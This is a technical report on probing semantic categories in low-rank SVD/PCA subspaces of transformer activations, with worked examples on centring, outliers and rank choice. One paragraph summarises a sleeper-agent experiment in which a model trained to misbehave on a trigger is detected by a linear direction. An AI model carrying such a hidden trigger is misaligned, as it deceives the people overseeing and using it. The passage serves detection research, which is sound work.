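# Probing semantic categories in low-rank subspaces of transformer activations

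## What subspace probing measures

Subspace probing tests what information a language model's activations carry about the text it processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. A researcher records them for a set of words or sentences, compresses them to a few directions, and checks whether a simple classifier can still tell apart categories such as animals and tools, or physics questions and biology questions. The method combines two older ones. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a factorisation from linear algebra, finds the directions along which data extend furthest. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's activations instead of on text.

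### From text to an activation matrix

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the passage through layer l as follows, omitting a normalisation step:

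h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector after layer l is the initial token vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the vector of d numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer.

There is no reason to expect each of the d numbers in a residual stream activation to represent something on its own. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all d numbers.

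To find directions they need many activations side by side. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) contains a concrete case. The experimenters filled the template "The month of the year is x" with the names of months, ran the prompts through Google's Gemma 2 2B, and saved the residual stream at the end of each of its 26 layers, where d is 2304. Taking one activation per month and stacking the twelve as rows gives, for each layer, a matrix with 12 rows and 2304 columns. In general N items give an activation matrix with N rows and d columns. (Some authors, Barez and colleagues among them, stack activations as columns, which swaps the roles of the two outer factors in the decomposition below and changes nothing else.)

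### Singular vectors, centring and projection

The SVD factors the activation matrix X as X = USVᵀ. The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. Each row of US gives one item's coordinates along the columns of V.

One can also find the directions one at a time. The first singular vector, v₁, is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of the activations' squared projections onto it, and that sum is s₁². The second, v₂, maximizes the same sum among unit vectors orthogonal to v₁, and so on. Keeping only the first k directions gives the rank-k matrix closest to X in the least-squares sense. This procedure optimizes the reconstruction of the values in X and doesn't use category labels.

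Principal component analysis (PCA) centres a matrix by subtracting the average row μ from every row, then takes the SVD. The right singular vectors of the centred matrix are the principal components, and sᵢ² divided by N − 1 is the variance of the data along the i-th component. Because the centred rows sum to zero, each row is determined by the others, so N rows span at most N − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies how the language of a mathematics problem shows in a model's activations, using one average for each of eleven languages. These averages can differ along at most ten independent directions, and averages for the twelve months could differ along at most eleven.

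Projecting an activation x onto the first k components means computing z = Vₖᵀ(x − μ), where Vₖ holds the k kept directions as columns. The result is a list of k numbers. The projection discards the part of x orthogonal to the kept directions, so two activations that differ only in that part have identical coordinates.

### Four activations by hand

In an example with N = 4 items and d = 2, the activations are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both columns average to zero, so the matrix is centred. The squares sum to 16 in the first column and 4 in the second, and the products of the paired entries sum to zero. The right singular vectors are therefore the two coordinate axes, with singular values √16 = 4 and √4 = 2. The first direction accounts for 16/20 = 80% of the variance.

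Now let the category be the sign of the second coordinate, and project onto the first direction alone.

| Activation | Category | Coordinate left at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | plus | 2 |
| (2, −1) | minus | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | plus | −2 |
| (−2, −1) | minus | −2 |

The rank-1 projection leaves two values, 2 and −2, each shared by one plus item and one minus item. Any rule based on these values labels one item correctly at each value, so every rank-1 probe scores two out of four, which is chance. At rank 2, the rule "plus if the second coordinate exceeds zero" labels all four correctly. The rank-1 projection keeps 80% of the variance but loses all information about the category. If the category were instead the sign of the first coordinate, the same projection would allow a perfect score.

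Adding 10 to every second coordinate shows the effect of centring. The rows become (2, 11), (2, 9), (−2, 11) and (−2, 9). Centring removes the shift, so a rank-1 probe stays at chance. Without centring, the squared singular values are 404 and 16. The leading direction is now the second axis, with 96% of the squared length, and a rank-1 probe classifies every item correctly. The differences between the items have not changed; the 96% mostly reflects how far their mean is from the origin. Anyone who reads "rank 1, 100% accuracy" in a published study therefore needs to know whether the researchers centred the matrix before decomposing it.

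### The probe and its test items

A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wz + b), where z is the projected activation, W and b are parameters the researcher fits to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a category. A simpler probe averages the training activations of each category and assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average.

A probe's accuracy should be measured on items that were not used to fit it. Suppose a researcher trains the nearest-average probe at rank 2 on just two of the four activations above, (2, 1) for plus and (−2, −1) for minus, and tests it on the other two. The test item (2, −1) is a minus, but its squared distance is 4 to the plus average and 16 to the minus average, so the probe labels it plus. The probe also mislabels (−2, 1), a plus item, as minus. Training accuracy is therefore 100%, while test accuracy is zero. Both coordinates matched the category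 in the training pair, and the first, being larger, dominated the distances. The same problem can occur in real data when, for example, all the animal sentences are longer than the tool sentences. A careful study also computes μ and the singular vectors from the training rows only and applies them unchanged to the test rows.

### Why reduce the rank at all

Projecting activations onto a low-rank subspace can discard a category, but it also reduces overfitting. A linear probe for two categories has one weight per coordinate and one offset. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4096, that makes 4097 fitted numbers for the full activation and 11 at rank 10. With 60 training items in the full space, some linear probe will fit any assignment of labels, provided the points are affinely independent, as they almost always are. At rank 10, by Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe can perfectly fit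 only about one in seven million of the possible labellings. A perfect fit at rank 10 is therefore some evidence that the activations encode the categories, while a perfect fit in the full space is not.

Another reason to use a low-rank subspace is that people can inspect a few coordinates. Psychologists have long known that human ratings of words on scales built from antonym pairs reduce to roughly three dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) applies PCA to a model's vectors for 32 such scales and measures how well the resulting three-dimensional subspace lines up with the human one.

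Reduction also puts layers in a common space. If a researcher projects every layer onto the same set of directions, the coordinates at layer 5 and layer 20 refer to the same axes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) holds a set of reference directions fixed across depth for this reason, so that differences between layers reflect the activations rather than a change of axes.

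How much the reduction loses depends on the data. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) analyzes six open models and reports that 30 principal components, out of roughly 5000 dimensions, account for between 40% and 90% of the variability. At 90%, it is fair to call activations low-dimensional, as people often do when citing such figures, but at 40% most of the variance lies outside the subspace. Variance is also only a proxy for what the researcher cares about, as the four activations show. Barez and colleagues list "variance aligns with features" as the assumption behind PCA and report that PCA did worse than most alternatives in a concept detection benchmark. A section below covers the choice of k.

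### Where the method comes from

The practice is older than transformers. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, applied the SVD to tables of word counts from 1000 to 2000 document abstracts and kept about 100 directions, so that a search could find relevant documents that shared no word with the query. They chose k by retrieval performance, and acknowledged picking the nine titles in their illustrative example so that two dimensions would suffice. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers later looked for meaning in the leading components of word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) tested a linear classifier on the first n components, with n from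 2 to 300, and found that about ten were enough for verb tense. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, applied low-rank probing to models whose vectors depend on context. They trained a matrix B with k rows so that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between two words' activations matched the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. On the large version of BERT, an early transformer, the probe recovered 82.5% of the tree's edges on test sentences, against 59.8% for the best baseline. Raising k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, although the activations had 768 or 1024 dimensions. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating Semantic Subspaces of Transformer Sentence Embeddings through Linear Structural Probing*, extended the approach to the meaning of whole sentences.

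Hewitt and Manning used labels to find their subspace, whereas latent semantic analysis and PCA use only the spread of the data. If a supervised search succeeds at rank 10, it shows that some ten-dimensional subspace works. If the ten leading principal components succeed, they show that one particular subspace works, which is more surprising, provided that the categories were not used at any step in choosing it.

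### Readable, located, used

When a probe scores well in a subspace, researchers tend to make one of three claims: the category can be read from the subspace, the category is mainly encoded there, or the model uses the subspace to handle the category. The score supports only the first claim.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021) define readability precisely in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. A subspace encodes a task if the best probe restricted to it has held-out accuracy within a tolerance α of the best probe on the full activation. They set α to 0.05 and searched for the smallest dimension that qualifies. For 45 part-of-speech tags at layer 8 of BERT, a seven-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation was enough, at about 88% accuracy. A control task with the same number of labels, assigned arbitrarily to words, needed 256 dimensions, so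 seven dimensions are not enough for every labelling.

Whether information can be read from a model's activations depends on the kind of probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the structural probe, explains that a probe tests whether a model encodes something in a way the probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, so the output stage could usually extract the answer from its activations. But in runs where the model had not arranged its numbers in a circle, a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a category is absent.

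Showing that a category lies mainly in one subspace requires testing what is outside that subspace. If each of the four activations had a third coordinate that copied the second, so that (2, 1) became (2, 1, 1), a probe on either the second or the third axis alone would be perfect. Neither axis would be the category's sole location, and a probe's score on one would not reveal the other. A researcher can remove the subspace from the activations and probe what remains, or compare the subspace with others of the same rank. *Beyond Accuracy* compares the language subspaces with high-variance directions found without language labels and with a random span, to test whether the apparent language structure is specific to the language subspaces.

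Random spans can be strong baselines. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its prompt. The experimenters built a single direction from pairs of questions and answers unrelated to the trigger, and it still ranked triggered prompts above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. They suggest that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. This makes triggered prompts easier to detect, but it also means that a direction can separate two categories almost perfectly without being the only one that encodes the distinction.

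Whether a model uses a category depends on what later components do with the activation. In the copied-coordinate example, suppose the next component reads the activation h through fixed weights w = (0, 0, 1), so that it responds only to the number wᵀh. The probe on the second axis remains perfect, yet setting the second coordinate to zero in every activation would not change that component's output. Saurez and colleagues prove that if a component decodes a feature linearly, the relevant part of the activation must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. The theorem assumes that the model decodes the feature in this way, so it cannot establish whether the model does so for animals versus tools. A probe cannot establish this either, because the researcher fits its weights to the labels and they need not resemble w. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation inside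 the subspace and observe the model's output.

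## Collecting activations and choosing the matrix to decompose

Before computing an SVD, a researcher chooses which items to run through the model, at which token to record the activations, and how to scale them. Each choice changes the singular values, sometimes enough to move a category out of the directions a study keeps. Researchers usually decompose the activations, but they have also applied the SVD to category averages, the weights of trained probes, and the model's own weight matrices.

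### Choosing the items

The leading singular vectors reflect whatever differs most within the item set, which in ordinary text may well not be the category of interest. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words in 41,095 English sentences that occur in two grammatical classes (such as *walk*, a noun or a verb), and divided the variation among their activations into four parts. Across six models, the identity of the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, its class for 1% to 3%, the combination of word and class for 2% to 8%, and the surrounding sentence for 56% to 72%. Semantic categories could account for a larger share than these grammatical classes, but the first components of activations from natural text will probably still describe mostly words and contexts.

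When Houghton and colleagues averaged out the sentences, the class accounted for 4% to 10% of what remained. A template such as "The month of the year is x" has a similar effect because it holds the context constant, and it also reduces the number of directions along which the activations vary. The measured dimensionality of activations therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, and figures from two studies are comparable only if their prompts were similarly varied.

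Templates can also tie a category to a particular wording. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built 200 pairs of prompts for each of six contrasts, such as high against low stakes. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, preceded by different fixed sentences. For the contrast in effort, one prefix asks for an immediate answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers, a linear probe distinguished the two conditions with 100% accuracy at the output of the first layer. Li and colleagues interpret this as early encoding of an internal state, but a probe that merely detected the words of the prefix could score just as well. Accuracy on this contrast fell to 72% on questions from another benchmark, but that test kept the same prefixes, so even a perfect score would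 not have ruled out the simpler explanation. The remedy is to write several wordings for each category and keep some of them for the test set.

The proportions of the categories also affect the decomposition. If two category averages are a distance δ apart and a fraction p of the items belongs to one category, the difference between the averages contributes a variance of p(1 − p)δ² along the line joining them. This is 0.25δ² for an even split and 0.09δ² for a 90:10 split. With the uneven split, the category difference contributes about a third as much variance and may drop several places in the ranking, even though the averages are the same.

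The same arithmetic applies to irrelevant differences. Suppose half of the physics questions and half of the biology questions are multiple choice and the rest are open. The format averages are 6 units apart, and the subject averages are 2 units apart in a perpendicular direction. Format contributes a variance of 9 and subject a variance of 1, so the format direction comes first. Subtracting each format's average, instead of the overall average, removes the format difference and leaves the subject difference intact. This works only because both subjects have the same mix of formats. If all the physics questions were multiple choice and all the biology questions open, the subtraction would also remove the subject difference.

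### Choosing the token

Each item yields one activation per token, but the matrix needs one row per item. In models that generate text from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Li and colleagues record the last token's activation, the only one that can reflect the whole prompt.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) collects activations for single words by putting each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" before city names, and recording the activation at the word's last token. The phrase can help clarify which meaning of the word is intended. Accuracy on a currency task was much lower without it, possibly because a word like "real" is hard to recognise as a currency on its own. On a list of common capital cities, however, accuracy was slightly higher without the phrase.

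Prompts often end in different words, so a matrix of last-token activations also captures the identity of those words. Word identity is likely to be prominent, given the 19% to 38% that Houghton and colleagues attribute to it. Ending every prompt with the same token, such as a question mark, avoids this problem.

The alternative is to average the activations over all tokens, which helps if enough of them carry the category. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, each with independent noise of variance σ². Averaging divides the noise variance by 20. If every token carries the category difference δ, as might happen with the subject of a passage, the average keeps all of δ, and the ratio of squared difference to noise variance rises from δ²/σ² to 20δ²/σ². If only one token carries it, such as "hammer" in a sentence about a kitchen, the average shifts by only δ/20 and the ratio falls to δ²/(20σ²). The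 gain is smaller in practice because noise in real prompts is not independent across tokens. Averaging is still more likely to help separate physics from biology than animals from tools.

### Outlier coordinates

Sometimes the first singular vector reflects a single coordinate rather than words or contexts. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions", often just one to three, dominated measures of similarity between activations in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) described a more extreme case, in which individual activations are up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They appear at particular tokens, such as the first one, and keep nearly the same value whatever the input. More recently,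 Houghton and colleagues rescaled every coordinate because a few rogue ones would otherwise dominate any subspace estimated from the raw activations.

For example, suppose d = 4096, with 4094 coordinates of variance 1 and two outlier coordinates with a standard deviation of 100, all independent. The outliers contribute 20,000 of the total variance of 24,094, or 83%, and the first two principal components span those two coordinates. Now suppose animals and tools differ by 0.5 in each of 100 ordinary coordinates. The category averages are then √(100 × 0.25) = 5 standard deviations apart, and a linear rule along the line between them labels over 99% of items correctly. But the difference adds only 5²/4 = 6.25 to the variance along that line, so the category direction comes third even in a very large sample. A probe on the first two components therefore scores at chance, although they account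 for 83% of the variance.

This failure is easy to spot in the singular vector. A unit vector spread evenly over 4096 coordinates has entries of about 1/64, or 0.016. If one entry is 0.9, the component is mostly that one coordinate.

Massive activations cause a less visible problem when a researcher averages over tokens. Suppose one coordinate equals 2000 at the first token of every prompt and is close to zero elsewhere. Its average is 100 in a 20-token prompt and 80 in a 25-token prompt, so the average depends on prompt length. If the animal sentences are longer than the tool sentences, the first component will separate them by length rather than meaning. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this, as long as no other token has a massive activation.

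### Centring and rescaling

Without centring, the first singular vector can describe the mean of the activations instead of the differences between them, as the example with four activations showed. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting false answers, summarises each layer by the first right singular vector of its uncentred activations and calls this the dominant direction of variation. When the mean is large compared with the spread around it, this vector points almost exactly along the mean. The paper's comparison of layers may therefore mostly reflect differences in their means rather than in how activations vary within each layer.

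Centring doesn't help with outlier coordinates that vary a lot, so Houghton and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate the same variance. In the example with 4096 coordinates, the category direction then ranks first. Rescaling also amplifies coordinates that barely vary, and their variation may be mostly noise. Because the singular vectors now refer to the rescaled space, applying one to an original activation requires dividing each of the vector's entries by the standard deviation of that coordinate. Directions that were perpendicular generally won't be after this conversion. A milder option is to drop the few outlier coordinates and leave the rest unchanged. If the two options lead to different conclusions about a category, a study should report both.

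Unit-normalising divides each activation by its length, so that a few long activations can't dominate the decomposition. This is reasonable because attention modules and MLPs in most current models normalise the residual stream before using it, so an activation's length hardly affects what they compute. But if one coordinate has outlier values, normalising can spread its variation to the other coordinates. For example, the activations (100, 1, 2) and (50, 1, 2) differ only in their first coordinate, but after normalising they are about (1.00, 0.01, 0.02) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.04), which differ almost entirely in the other two. It is therefore safer to deal with outliers before normalising.

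### Six matrices to decompose

The table compares the matrices that researchers have used to obtain directions. C stands for the number of categories.

| Matrix | Uses category labels? | What the leading vectors mean | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, centred | No | Directions along which the items vary most | Context, wording or outlier coordinates take the first places |
| Category means, centred | Yes | Directions along which the category averages lie furthest apart | At most C − 1 directions, which miss category differences that vary from word to word |
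| Paired differences | Yes, in the construction of the pairs | Changes that are large or recur across pairs | One large contrast dominates |
| Trained probe weights | Yes | Directions to which the probe gives the largest weights | Large weights may only compensate for small activations |
| Unembedding matrix | No | Directions that change the model's next-token scores most | The leading directions may have nothing to do with the categories |
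| Attention weights | No, but someone has to select the attention heads | Directions from which the selected heads copy most strongly | The result depends on which heads the researcher selects |

Where labels enter the matrix, the researcher must build it from training items only, to avoid the selection leakage that a later section covers.

### Category means

A matrix of means for C categories has C rows, and centring leaves at most C − 1 independent directions. With two categories, such as animals and tools, the only direction is the line between their means, so the researcher has no rank to choose.

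However, the averages contain noise, which adds up over thousands of dimensions. With d = 4096, 20 items per category and noise of equal size in every coordinate, noise alone puts two averages √(2 × 4096/20) ≈ 20 standard deviations apart. Houghton and colleagues correct for this by splitting their observations into two halves and computing the averages in each. They measure the size of an effect as the dot product of the two estimates, instead of the squared length of one. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average, while a real difference appears in both.

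A single direction may also miss much of the category. Houghton and colleagues write the average activation of word i in class c as

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

where μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word has in common across classes, β(c) is what the class has in common across words, and γ(i, c) is the rest, for instance whatever is peculiar to *walk* as a verb. The category means capture only β. To test what they miss, Houghton and colleagues removed the β direction from all activations and trained a separate probe for each word. In the largest model of each of the two families they studied, these probes still told noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84%. With shuffled labels they scored about 50%. The sentences around a noun differ from those around a verb, so context could explain part of this, though a separate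 analysis in the paper attributes only a small fraction of γ to context.

### Paired differences

Subtracting one member of a matched pair from the other removes everything the two have in common, such as the question in both prompts. Centring the matrix of these differences can remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). Without centring, the first singular vector lies along the first axis, which accounts for 27/29 = 93% of the squared length and represents the change common to all the pairs. Centring subtracts the mean, (3, 0), from each row and leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The first singular vector now lies along the second axis, which represents only how the pairs differ from one another.

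Li and colleagues averaged the differences within each of their six contrasts and applied PCA to the six resulting vectors. The first component explained 68.0% of the variance in Meta's Llama-4-Scout, 72.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between 91.6% and 96.9% in three other Qwen3 models. But the weight vectors of the trained probes were almost perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.25. Li and colleagues attribute the large component to a signal, common to all six contrasts, that the prompt has been modified, and they believe the probes pick out directions specific to each contrast.

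The explanation doesn't fit the design very well. Both prompts in a pair have a prefix, so a signal that only marks the presence of a prefix would be equal in both and cancel in the subtraction. If Li and colleagues centred the six vectors, as is normal in PCA, that would also have removed any part that was the same in all six.

A dominant first component also doesn't require the contrasts to have anything in common. If six differences are mutually perpendicular, one of length 10 and five of length 1, the first component holds 95% of the variance because one contrast changes the activation more than the others do. An outlier coordinate could have the same effect. One way to tell these cases apart is to scale the six differences to equal length and decompose them without centring. Each direction in the perpendicular example would then hold one sixth of the squared length, whereas a component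 common to all six would stay dominant. The small cosines between the probes don't show whether the contrasts have something in common, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

### Trained probe weights

A linear probe with C outputs has a weight matrix W with C rows and d columns, and the right singular vectors of W are directions in activation space. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used these directions to study how image models represent distance from the camera in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*. Their linear probe assigns each patch of a photograph to one of 256 depth ranges, so W has rank at most 256. They projected the activations onto the first k right singular vectors and passed the result to the same probe without refitting it. For MAE, a model that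 learns by filling in hidden parts of images, 32 directions recovered over 98% of the full probe's accuracy. DINOv2 needed 64 or more, and its full probe was far more accurate (92% against 60% for MAE).

As controls, Zhou and colleagues tried random subspaces of the same rank, and activations with the first k directions removed. Accuracy fell below 18% in both cases. This shows that the probe depends on its leading directions, but it is weak evidence about where the model encodes depth. A frozen probe has very little weight outside its leading directions, so it would fail on the remainder even if a refitted probe could succeed there.

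They also retrained the probe from three random starting points. For DINOv2, subspaces of up to 16 directions were nearly the same each time (similarity above 0.93), but those with 64 or more had low similarity. Some of the directions that DINOv2 needs for full accuracy therefore depend on the training run, so a study that interprets individual directions should include this check.

How far one can truncate W depends on how many separate things the probe predicts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Their linear probes predict whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. The probes have 192 rows of weights in total, with d = 512, and reach 99%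 accuracy. Truncating the weights to rank 80 lowers accuracy to 85%, while rank 120 keeps it at 99%. Adding the same amount to all three scores of a square leaves the prediction unchanged, so each square needs only two directions. The probes therefore need at most 128 directions, and rank 120 is only a small reduction from that.

80 directions might still be enough for an accurate probe. The SVD gives the best rank-80 approximation to the weights, but a probe trained at rank 80 from the start might do better. Lee and colleagues also trained a probe that builds its predictions from one set of vectors for squares and another for the state of a square. It has as many parameters as the rank-80 truncation and is close to perfect, which they take as evidence of structure beyond low rank. However, their probe uses 52 × 2 = 104 directions, compared with 80 for the truncation, so some of its advantage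 may come from the higher rank alone.

Large weights also don't reliably indicate importance. If one coordinate varies between −0.01 and 0.01 and another between −1 and 1, and both contribute equally to a prediction, the weight on the first must be 100 times larger. The first coordinate will then dominate the leading singular vector of W. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe avoids this.

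### The model's own weights

Researchers can also take directions from the model's weights, which requires neither category labels nor recorded activations. The unembedding matrix, for instance, converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Changing the activation along the matrix's leading right singular vectors affects those scores most, while changing it along the last ones hardly affects them.

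To detect false answers, Hu and colleagues project the activation at each token of an answer onto roughly the last 5% of the directions and train a small neural network on the result. The network's score is the probability that it ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B on the question set NQ Open, the score was 89.4%, compared with 59.5% for directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and 70.4% for features of the same size without any projection. On TruthfulQA, the three scores were 88.5%, 75.8% and 73.5%.

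The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the trailing directions are useful for this task. It doesn't show that they hold reasoning, although Hu and colleagues call them the "reasoning subspace". Directions with little or no effect on the unembedding matrix's output could hold anything that earlier layers have left there. Hu and colleagues also compared sizes from 32 to 1024 directions and found that 256 gave the best detection performance. A later section examines this kind of selection.

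Most models multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the unembedding, so a researcher who repeats this decomposition should first multiply the matrix's columns by the same factors. Subtracting the average row also helps, because a direction that raises all token scores equally has no effect on the model's predictions. Even with both adjustments, the leading directions may not relate to animals and tools, because the matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary, common or rare.

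Attention weights allow a more targeted choice. Each attention head has its own value and output matrices, and their product determines what the head copies from one token position to another. Earlier work had identified heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meaning of a word and heads that copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for 80 of the meaning-copying heads and multiplied the activations by the sum. They tested the result on analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing. The answer was correct 80% of the time, against 47% with the original activations. The token-copying heads did better on changes of spelling, such as *code* to *coding*. Pluralising nouns worked with either set of heads, but pluralising verbs worked only with the token-copying ones, perhaps because a verb's plural form depends more on grammatical agreement than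 on meaning.

Each head's product has low rank, but the sum over 80 heads has full rank, so multiplying by it discards nothing and only stretches some directions more than others. Feucht and colleagues then cut the sum to its first 256 singular directions, out of 4096, and accuracy held up. They ran this test only at the layer that had worked best for each task. To get a probing subspace from such a sum, a researcher should project the activations onto its leading right singular vectors, which are the directions the heads copy from. The left singular vectors are the directions in which the heads add their output to the residual stream.

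## Deciding how many singular vectors to keep

After decomposing the activation matrix, a researcher chooses the rank k, the number of singular vectors to keep. Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing k, but the rules measure different things and can give values as far apart as 1 and 59 on the same data.

Most of the rules use the eigenvalues λᵢ = sᵢ²/(N − 1), which are the variances along the principal components and, in descending order, form the spectrum. The rules are easiest to compare on a simple spectrum with one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred of 0.1, for a total variance of 100. Activations can have a spectrum of roughly this shape when one outlier coordinate or one difference in prompt format dominates.

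### Variance thresholds and the elbow

A common rule keeps the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λᵢ) ≥ t

where t is usually 0.9 or 0.95. In the example, a 90% threshold keeps one direction and a 95% threshold keeps 51, since each direction after the first adds only 0.1% of the variance. The additional fifty are also an arbitrary half of the hundred. When eigenvalues are equal, any set of perpendicular directions that spans the same space is a valid result of the SVD. If the difference between animals and tools lies somewhere in that space, the kept directions will contain about half of its squared length on average.

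The rule assumes that directions with little variance don't matter, which was false for the four activations in the first section. It also doesn't account for noise. With 200 items and 4096 coordinates of pure independent noise, a 90% threshold keeps about 170 of the 199 available directions, none of which would recur in a new sample.

In 1966, Raymond Cattell proposed plotting the singular values in order and choosing the cutoff by eye, keeping the values before the "elbow" where the curve flattens. In the example, the elbow comes after the first direction. Gavish and Donoho (2013) explain in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* that this works when the data consist of a low-rank signal plus independent noise, because the singular values of the noise then form a block with a sharp upper edge, and the elbow lies at that edge. A spectrum that declines smoothly has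 no such edge. For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, the curve seems to bend on ordinary axes, but the bend moves as the plot includes more directions, and on logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals D. Small eigenvalues barely change it, so it works as a soft count of the large ones. In the example, which has one eigenvalue of 90 and 100 eigenvalues of 0.1, it is 100²/(90² + 100 × 0.1²) = 1.23. Without the first direction, it is 10²/(100 × 0.1²) = 100. A participation ratio close to 1 may mean only that one direction dominates, so a study should report the value both with and without that direction.

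The entropy-based effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, converts the singular values into shares pᵢ = sᵢ/Σsⱼ and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In the example this gives 59. If the shares are computed from variances instead, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ, the result is 2.2, because squaring increases the first direction's share. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "effective rank" for a third quantity. It cites Roy and Vetterli but counts the singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest. The small singular values in the example are 1/30 of the large one, so this count is 101 with a cutoff of 1% and 1 with a cutoff of 5%. *CAST* also applies the count to an estimated linear map from one layer to the next, so its figures don't describe the dimensionality of activations.

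Both measures depend on the number of items. For the participation ratio, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximation

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/d + 1/PR(true)

for large samples in which the activations have similar lengths. The 1/d term applies when the recorded coordinates are a sample from a larger set, as in recordings of brain cells. A researcher who records a model's entire activation can drop it. If the true value is 100, the measured one is then about 38 with 60 items, 67 with 200 and 91 with 1000. The bias comes from terms in the sums that use the same item more than once. Chun and colleagues leave those terms out, and their corrected estimate stays stable as the sample grows, including on activations from a large language model.

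Noise can instead raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers matrices in which each row is a token's average activation over several contexts. These averages contain noise of roughly equal size in every direction. Suppose the true averages vary along five directions, each with a variance of 10, and noise adds a variance of 0.05 in each of 4096 coordinates. The noise variance then totals 205, and the participation ratio is 126 instead of 5, regardless of how many rows the matrix has. In the paper, the variance of a token's activation across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so differences in uncorrected participation ratios would partly have reflected differences in noise. As with noisy category means, the correction is to split the contexts into two halves, compute the averages in each, and take the participation ratio of the covariance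 between the halves.

### Parallel analysis

These rules don't test whether a direction stands out from noise, and a large eigenvalue alone isn't enough to show that it does. With 200 items and 4096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the largest sample eigenvalue is about (1 + √(4096/200))² ≈ 30, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to provide a comparison. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the version in common use:

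1. Centre the matrix and compute its singular values.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately and compute the singular values again. Repeat this 19 times.
3. Keep the first direction if its singular value exceeds the first singular value of all 19 shuffled matrices. Then compare the second with the second, and stop at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles, pure noise passes the first comparison one time in twenty. Shuffling preserves the variance of each coordinate but breaks the correlations between coordinates, so the method assumes that noise is independent across coordinates. It also assumes that items are independent. Near-duplicate prompts can produce extra directions, because shuffling also removes the similarity between rows.

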